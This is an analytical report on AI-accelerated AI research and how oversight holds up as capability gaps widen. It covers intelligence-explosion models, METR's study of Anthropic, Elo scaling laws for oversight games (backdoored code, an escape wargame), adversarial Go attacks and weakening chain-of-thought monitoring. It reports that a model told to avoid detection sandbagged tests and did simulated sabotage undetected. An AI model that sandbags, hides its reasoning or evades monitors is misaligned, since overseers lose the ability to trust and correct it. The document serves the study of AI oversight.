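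Companies describe a slightly smaller gap. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy head, said internal models are sometimes weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about. The lag can be longer when a company deliberately holds a model back. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. A four-month delay at 29 points a year amounts to almost 10 points.

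Outsiders tend to underestimate these gaps, partly because they draw their trend lines through released models. Between April and November, loss fell by 0.013 across Anthropic's released models, but by 0.025 if the best internal model is the end point. The internal models' scores also rule out the idea that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

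The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor substitute for the missing data. Outsiders have often judged a model's strength by it, and American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced models. Anthropic has now disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that. Better methods had made them more capable without the increase in computation that outsiders were looking for.

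Even independent evaluators can pass on only part of what they learn. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff, but redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Before Kaplan published his charts, a security firm still using Fable 5.1 in November could see that the model was 4.8 points behind the best released Claude, but not that it was 11.7 points behind the best one Anthropic had.

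## Whether AI that builds AI will widen the gaps

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. If better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, progress will accelerate, and anyone relying on AI from a few months ago will face a wider gap.

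How far AI that builds AI could widen the gaps between generations depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long each round of improvement takes.

Earlier forecasts dealt mainly with hardware. In 2023 Tom Davidson modelled how much more computing power it would take to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His central estimate was that the transition would take about three years. Researchers have more recently studied whether better software alone could make progress explode, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A software improvement can be used in further research almost at once, whereas a new generation of chips can take years to design and manufacture.

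### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Most recent models of the loop come down to one equation:

Ȧ = kA^r

A measures how good AI is, Ȧ is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent r determines whether progress speeds up. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each of the first four doublings takes if the first takes a year.

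| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

When r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. In the equation, A becomes infinite at that point, a vertical asymptote that mathematicians call a singularity. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation could still describe much of the growth before some limit stopped it.

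The value of r reflects two effects that economists have studied in other industries. Adding researchers speeds up progress by an amount that depends on a parameter, λ. Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures, at a rate that depends on a second parameter, β. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Full automation changes this because better software enlarges the workforce. If a developer makes its AI researchers twice as efficient, it can run twice as many on the same chips. The exponent then becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

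Chan and colleagues define r slightly differently, as λ ÷ β, and call it the "returns to research effort". Their r passes 1 when the exponent does, and the two are almost equal when β is close to 1, as it is in the estimates they use.

### From a value of r to a date

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They then calculate how progress would accelerate once AI did all the research:

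1. The exponent is 1 + 1.40 − 1.01, or 1.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.
2. The pace becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself that many times is about 10.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training.
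4. Nine doublings, rounding up, take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

Within about a year and a half of full automation, AI would be making as much progress every five weeks as the field now makes in a year. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else holds research back.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 1.1 instead of 1.39, the same calculation would give about five years, and if it were below 1, the pace would never rise. The history favours acceleration, but Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could be low enough for progress to fade in two of the three subfields.

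The average λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, but researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ord notes that the standard theory sets λ at 1 or less. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, a tenfold pace would take about 23 months. The most likely reason for the high figure, which Chan and colleagues raise themselves, is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period as the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. The true r on a fixed stock of chips would then be lower.

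Other omissions could make it higher. Most estimates of r cover only pretraining, although much recent progress has come from later stages of training. They also treat a more intelligent AI as equivalent to more researchers, when even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Nobody has tested the equation at close to the speeds in question, because the industries that economists used to check it grew by a few per cent a year.

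From the start, the automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that current agents use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low.

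Having more researchers would affect defenders differently from having better ones. Ord points out that models in which A stands for efficiency strictly describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. If a developer could run a hundred times as many copies of the same model, defenders would face more copies, but none would do anything they hadn't seen before. The capability gap between successive models widens when the developer uses that labour to build a more capable model.

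### Why generation time matters

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped with the next. But models can help with research only after somebody has built them. Ord compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them. The volume therefore rises in steps too short to notice, whereas the steps in AI can last months.

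Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time. If it is fixed, or can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by a particular date, however much it gains per round. Ord proves that progress has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total.
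- The gains from all the rounds, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, add up to infinity.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

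Progress has a vertical asymptote only if the generation time falls quickly enough. If the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 of them would fit into the first ten years, but no finite period would contain infinitely many. Progress could then be extremely fast without ever having a vertical asymptote. If the generation time falls as fast as it does in Solomonoff's example, even adding the same amount each round is enough to produce one.

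Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum. An AI might improve the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes to make unless the model itself improved. Better pretraining takes months, and a replacement for today's chip-making technology could take decades.

If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, computers would be 32 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast. They would then get 16 times faster every year. Ord likewise warns that ruling out an asymptote doesn't make self-improvement safe, since just running today's research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress each year.

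Ord expects an explosion to have three phases, starting from the exponential progress that human researchers already produce. In the first, AI shortens the generation time and the growth rate climbs. In the second, the generation time has reached its minimum, and growth is exponential again but faster than it was under human researchers. In the third, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit. The limit might come from the chips, the training data or the basic design of neural networks, and could be far below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

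### Many small steps or a few large ones

The same annual progress can come in steps of different sizes. Suppose progress becomes ten times as fast as today. If a developer still takes three months to produce each model, successive models will be 30 months of today's progress apart, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the developer instead produces a model every nine days, successive models will be three months of today's progress apart, but people will have only nine days to check each one.

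Both schedules would make bootstrapping harder, and the nine-day schedule would also create about ten times as many chances a year for a hidden flaw to pass from one model to the next.

Slow training therefore both helps and hurts defenders. A minimum generation time rules out the most extreme explosion, but if the pace of progress keeps rising while the generation time stays the same, each new model will be a larger jump. Ord lists such jumps among the dangers of self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from harm caused by AIs of intermediate ability. He also expects a wider gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind.

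Generation times are hard to observe from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. They finished a month or two apart, but the generation time may have been longer, because if the training runs overlapped, each model could have been ready too late to help much with the next.

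### What could hold research back

Even if r is above 1, research could run short of something that AI labour can't replace, most obviously computing power. Millions of AI researchers would have to test their ideas on the same supply of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analysed the limited data on this in 2025. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Greater efficiency wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion.

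Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments can miss what works on the largest models, but researchers already predict some results from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. This is probably the most important open question about the speed of an explosion, and only the companies have the data to answer it.

Data is less likely to be the main constraint on AI research. New internet text is on course to become too scarce after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. But in mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. Much AI research also allows this, since an agent can change code, run it and see whether the result improves. Feedback in biology is often slower and more expensive. An explosion might therefore start with skills that a computer can score, widening the gap in coding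 and hacking before the gap in biology.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and a few of them could limit the whole process. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid progress on tasks with clear goals. On a test of whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose the goals. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people could complete in hours or days.

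In theory, a few tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Davidson and three co-authors, who found that automation could overcome such bottlenecks if it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware. Whether it will depends on which tasks stay hard and how much research relies on them, and there are no good data on either.

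Training runs, which can take three months or more, are the clearest limit on how quickly one AI generation can follow another. Developers can get around this limit by training an existing model further, or by making training more efficient so that they reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, which keeps the steps between generations small, or use the full three months to train a better one. Competition to have the strongest model favours the second option, which makes the steps larger.

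### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi, who quotes their report at length, they could see test scores for unreleased models, years of data on training efficiency, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also conducted about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

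METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The most precise evidence came from Anthropic's version of ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

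Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, and attributed this to models that reason at length before answering. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as crediting human research, not help from AI, for the gains it could identify in Mythos.

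METR also looked for other causes, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which METR considers very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which would help to reconcile its finding with Anthropic's account of Mythos.

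Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed. Such estimates have been badly wrong before. In METR's own experiment from early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower (METR, 2026). Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the programmers had greatly overestimated how much the tools helped. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but got unreliable results, partly because many programmers refused to work without AI.

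Code output is a firmer starting point, but it also needs interpretation. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code as before AI. That doesn't make them eight times as productive, because researchers also do other work and people write more code when it becomes easier. If coding was originally a third of the job and researchers still spend a third of their time on it, then in the simplest version of Kwa's model, eight times as much code doubles their overall productivity (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa argued that the true multiplier was plausibly above two.

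Making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same amount, because research also needs computing power. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, disputed this and argued that making labour 40 times as fast would do much more than double progress. Later events favour Redwood, since by October the pace had roughly doubled while staff, even by their own generous estimate, were only 12 times as productive.

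Anthropic's redactions are the report's main weakness. The company redacted a text of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

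The estimate could also be too high. ECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at messy tasks, which make up most of oversight. If models improve twice as fast at tasks with clear answers but more slowly at judging research, each generation will have more trouble supervising its successor than ECI scores suggest.

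For now, people still direct AI development. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, though there are some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. In ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gives METR's view that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

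### Forecasts for 2027

Zvi says METR's estimate for Anthropic moved many people towards shorter forecasts. He writes that a doubled pace is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation could mean full recursive self-improvement in less than a year.

Zvi also quotes Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share of research that AI completed with little supervision rose by 25 percentage points in five months. At 5 points a month, the remaining 74 points would take about 15 months from August 2026, until late 2027.

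Other assumptions lead to much later dates. METR's *Notes* lists a simpler model, with only eight parameters, that Kwa derived in February 2026 from one by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Kwa used it to forecast that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032. METR's study of Anthropic came later, and its evidence would probably bring that date forward, but the difference also shows how much such dates depend on the model.

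The most serious objection to the early dates is that they use AI's success as an assistant to predict when it will replace the people it assists. Companies hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the research may take much longer to automate than the first. Anthropic reports large gaps in AI's ability to choose what to work on, which is part of what the best researchers do. Ord cautions on mathematical grounds that a feedback loop can speed up for a while and then fade, so measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

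Those who expect rapid automation can reply that sceptics have recently been too cautious. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but one company's results over one year can't show that the trend will continue through the hardest tasks.

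The gaps could widen a great deal even if the objection is right. Suppose that for years people keep doing a tenth of the research at their present speed, while AI does the rest ten times as fast as people could. Research would then take 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 10, or 0.19, of the time it takes people alone, which makes it about five times as fast. A defender three months behind would be missing progress that people alone would need nearly sixteen months to make.

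## How oversight success changes with the capability gap

A defender three months behind the leading AI could have a good chance of stopping it or almost none, depending on how fast the weaker side's chances fall as the capability gap grows. A few researchers have tried to measure that rate with Elo ratings, a system designed for ranking chess players.

### The Elo formula

Every player has a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings is the Elo gap. The weaker player's chance of winning is:

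P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. The weaker player's chance of winning is 36 per cent at a gap of 100 rating points, 24 per cent at 200, 9 per cent at 400 and 1 per cent at 800. Each extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The weaker player's chance falls smoothly as the gap grows, so on this measure a small increase in the gap never takes a defender from a good chance of success to almost none.

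But a defence usually involves more than one contest, and its success depends heavily on which side has to win them all. If there are ten contests and the defender must win every one, a defender as strong as the attacker will succeed only about once in a thousand tries (0.5¹⁰). If the attacker must get past all ten checks before it can do any harm, an attacker 400 points stronger than the defender will succeed 39 per cent of the time (0.91¹⁰). Both calculations assume that the contests are independent, but the difference shows that the design of a defence can matter as much as the capability gap.

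### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to contests between AI models, in which one model plays an overseer and the other plays an attacker that tries to defeat the oversight. The contests used 14 models, from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1,103, to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, rated 1,377. These ratings are a rough measure of general ability and come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

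The models played four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) try to work out which other player is secretly against them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge (the overseer) decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a fault in a program and the overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides who won.

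From the results, Engels and colleagues gave each model two more ratings for each game, one as an overseer and one as an attacker. They expected these ratings to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some threshold, a model can't play the game at all, and getting a little smarter doesn't help. Above the threshold, skill rises in a straight line:

skill = starting level + slope × (general ability − threshold)

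At some point the model plays as well as possible, and more intelligence doesn't improve its results. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more intelligent than the other. Engels and colleagues tested the idea with a simple counting game and found all three stages.

The slope measures how much play improves as general ability rises. The table gives the pattern in each oversight game and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the attacker is 400 points ahead in general ability.

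| Game | Overseer's skill | Attacker's skill | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the attacker's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The 51.7 per cent success rate in Debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other three games, so their much lower rates are not directly comparable with Debate's. All four figures assume that the overseer works in the best number of stages, and oversight in a single stage could do worse.

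The slopes determine how the overseer's chance of winning changes as both sides improve. Suppose an overseer and an attacker are evenly matched in a game where the overseer's slope is 1 and the attacker's is 2. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the overseer's skill rises by 100 and the attacker's by 200, so the overseer's chance of winning drops from 50 to 36 per cent, even though the gap in general ability hasn't changed. If oversight of real AI works like this, AI generations will become harder to control even if the capability gap between them stays the same.

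Backdoor Code was the only one of the four games with this pattern. The overseers started with a large advantage, and even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. But the attackers improved faster. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models were better at producing a fault that worked, but no better at hiding it. This is mildly reassuring, because that source of improvement should run out once nearly every attempt works. However, models much stronger than ChatGPT-4o might also learn to hide faults better, which the experiment couldn't show.

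The exact percentages deserve little weight. The strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest, so the researchers never observed a 400-point gap. They got their figures by extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither side stops improving. The attackers were following instructions to misbehave, not pursuing goals of their own, and people could easily have spotted many of the hidden faults. Arena ratings depend partly on which answers people like. They also use a different scale from ECI, so nobody can put the 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's internal and released models into the formula.

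The evidence is firmer that oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the capability gap grows. Engels and colleagues write in their summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* that the overseer's chance of success falls quickly towards zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, though in Debate it levels off near 50 per cent. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which weak models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap became too large. METR tested something closer to real monitoring by giving agents a second task alongside an ordinary one and asking another model to notice it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the relative strength of the agent and the monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected the second task.

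### Oversight in stages

The bootstrapping plan, in which each generation helps control the next, replaces one large gap with several small ones. Engels and colleagues worked out when this helps. In their model, the AI that passed the previous step oversees the current one, and the plan succeeds only if every step succeeds.

The result depends on how much the task favours the overseer. Call this the overseer's advantage: the number of rating points by which an overseer would beat an attacker of equal general ability. When both sides' slopes are 1, the chance that all n steps succeed is:

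P = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((gap ÷ n − advantage) ÷ 400))]ⁿ

If the gap is 400 points and the overseer's advantage is also 400, the two cancel in a single step, and the overseer has a 50 per cent chance of success. With two steps, each gap is 200 points, so the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step. It wins each step 76 per cent of the time and both steps 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, it wins each one 85 per cent of the time but all four only 52 per cent of the time.

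The table adds two other cases.

| Steps | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 400, advantage 400 | Gap 800, advantage 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 27% |

If the overseer has no advantage, extra steps make oversight less likely to succeed. The overseer is weaker than the attacker at each step, however small the gap, so it has less than an even chance of winning each one and has to win them all. Splitting a 400-point gap in two helps only if the overseer's advantage is more than about 174 points.

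Splitting the gap into steps helps more when the gap is large. At 800 points, four steps raise the chance of successful oversight from 9 to 33 per cent, though the plan still fails about two times out of three. Using too many steps lowers the chance of success, because each step can fail. Where the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps for a gap of 1,500 points is about nine.

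Supporters of bootstrapping are therefore right that small gaps help, provided that the task favours the overseer enough to make each step fairly safe. When they say that research is easier to check than to do, they are claiming, in Elo terms, that the overseer has a large advantage. Disputes about whether people can check alignment research are about the size of that advantage. Developers can increase it by designing tasks that favour the overseer, without making the overseer more intelligent.

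An overseer would need a very large advantage to meet the safety standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that American rules require the risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. To lose only one contest in 10,000, an overseer would need an advantage of about 1,600 points after subtracting the capability gap.

The model also treats the steps as independent, although a hostile AI that gets through one step could weaken the checks on its successors. Errors could instead cancel out, for example if a later overseer notices what an earlier one missed. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest, so they have no evidence on which happens more often.

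They also propose measuring safety by a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50 per cent. If each generation brings a 10 per cent risk of losing control for good, the half-life is between six and seven generations. That is more than three years if a generation arrives every six months, but less than seven months if one arrives every month. If the risk is 1 per cent, the half-life is about 69 generations. Faster releases in smaller steps therefore improve safety only if the risk at each step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises.

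### What people add

The oversight games did not include the people that human-aided defence depends on. One way to include them is to count their help as extra rating points for the weaker side. If a defender is rated 400 points lower than its opponent and human help is worth 200 points, the defender's chance of winning rises from 9 to 24 per cent. If the help is worth 400 points, it rises to 50 per cent.

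Chess provides the best-known evidence that human help can be worth a lot. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers play in any combination. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote in 2010 that teams of people and machines had dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. This is close to what human-aided defence requires, because the side with the weaker machine won. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at directing the computers to examine positions deeply.

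Computer help can also narrow the performance gap between two people. Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess in 1998. A month later they drew 3–3 in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI can strengthen both sides of a contest, although here both players had similar machines.

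Barak and Edelman noted that the human contribution didn't last. In the 2000s, chess programs were excellent at calculating but made strategic mistakes that a good player could see. As the programs improved, there were fewer mistakes for a person to correct, and overruling the program became more likely to do harm. A person helps only while they know something the machine doesn't. This is a serious problem for human-aided defence, because people may have less to add with each new generation of AI.

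Some oversight tasks may also have a ceiling, where a wider capability gap stops mattering once the overseer is good enough. Top-level correspondence chess seems to have one. Players can consult engines for days over each move, and nearly every game between leading players is now a draw, which suggests that a defender with a good enough engine and plenty of time can hold out against a better one. Similarly, a simple program can check every step of a formal proof, and a cleverer author can't get an invalid step past it. But this helps only where people can state exactly what they need to check, and nobody can yet write a formal test for good intentions.

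People may be most useful for telling the AI overseer what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a problem that a 20-line program could solve perfectly. The models averaged about 61 per cent, not far above guessing. The more capable ones did not do detectably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect of capability. When seven of the models received a procedure to follow, their average rose from 59 to 84 per cent. This suggests that an overseer can fail because it doesn't know which comparison to make, and a person may be able to correct that without being smarter than either AI.

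This kind of help has to cover an enormous amount of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on how people could oversee the quantity of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. While a chess player had one game to think about, a developer's staff may have to choose which small part of the output of thousands of agents to examine.

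### Weaker programs that beat superhuman ones

Elo ratings assume that one number can describe a player's strength against every opponent. A Go program trained in 2022 is an exception. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained it to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs and far better than any person. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat it easily.

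No set of Elo ratings can describe a cycle in which KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the new program, and the new program beats KataGo. The new program's 97 per cent success rate against KataGo would normally mean a lead of about 600 points, yet it was generally a much weaker player. It won by steering games towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

In early 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the strategy and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program, without a computer's help during play. Researchers later tried to fix the weakness with further training and a different type of neural network. These changes stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still won.

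So a large capability gap doesn't guarantee that the stronger side wins. This is some of the best support for the third position, that people with weaker AI can match a stronger AI. If people can study a powerful model closely enough, they may find a weakness that remains despite its general ability.

But the attackers had an advantage that defenders might lack, because their program trained by playing repeatedly against KataGo, which didn't change in response. A developer that holds a new model's weights can similarly run as many tests as its budget allows before release, but somebody facing a rogue AI from another company can't. A model that detects it is being tested may also hide the behaviour the testers need to see, which wasn't a concern with KataGo.

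The same result should worry anyone who relies on AI monitors, because a monitor is also a neural network with blind spots, and an attacker may need to find only one. Which side benefits depends largely on which can practise against the other. Developers therefore have good reason to test new models intensively against older ones, while preventing the new models from experimenting on the systems that will later monitor them.

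### Training by a weaker teacher

Researchers have also studied whether a weak model can train a strong one, which is different from catching it misbehaving. In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, a result the team called "weak-to-strong generalization". With a training method that reinforced its confident answers, even when they differed from the labels, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks.

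The work showed that a teacher can be less capable than its student, even by several model generations. But GPT-4 still performed much worse than it would have after training on correct answers. The method did even worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task that matters for training assistants. By April 2026, Wen and colleagues' AI agents had found methods that, with small models, did almost as well on that task as training on correct answers. In August, Chen and colleagues used one Claude model to do much of the alignment training of a slightly stronger one.

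These successes involve a student that has no reason to resist. The strong model may already know how to do the task, so the weak labels only need to elicit that knowledge. A model with hidden goals might understand what its teacher wants equally well but learn only to produce answers the teacher accepts. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) raises the question of whether stronger models exploit the limits of their weaker supervisors. The share of the performance gap recovered measures average performance on a task, so it can't show whether the student is cheating.

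There is also little experience with these oversight methods outside the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading company using them in production. Companies do use AI monitors to watch their agents, but the recent evidence on those monitors is less encouraging.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

Most monitoring of AI agents uses the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The reasoning may reveal a plan before the model acts on it, an advantage that villagers in a game of Mafia don't have. Monitoring the reasoning works best if the model can't easily change what it writes.

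In March 2026, reasoning models seemed to have little control over their chains of thought, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring for safety. The limitation lasted less than six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change its written reasoning in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent.

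OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors have become substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out simulated sabotage undetected. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, suggest that the length of task Astra can do without writing any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so monitors should still have a better chance of catching misbehaviour on tasks that require a lot of written reasoning.

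This looks like a trend as models become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better pretraining and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over the reasoning they do write. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent.

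The AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from its own tests. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

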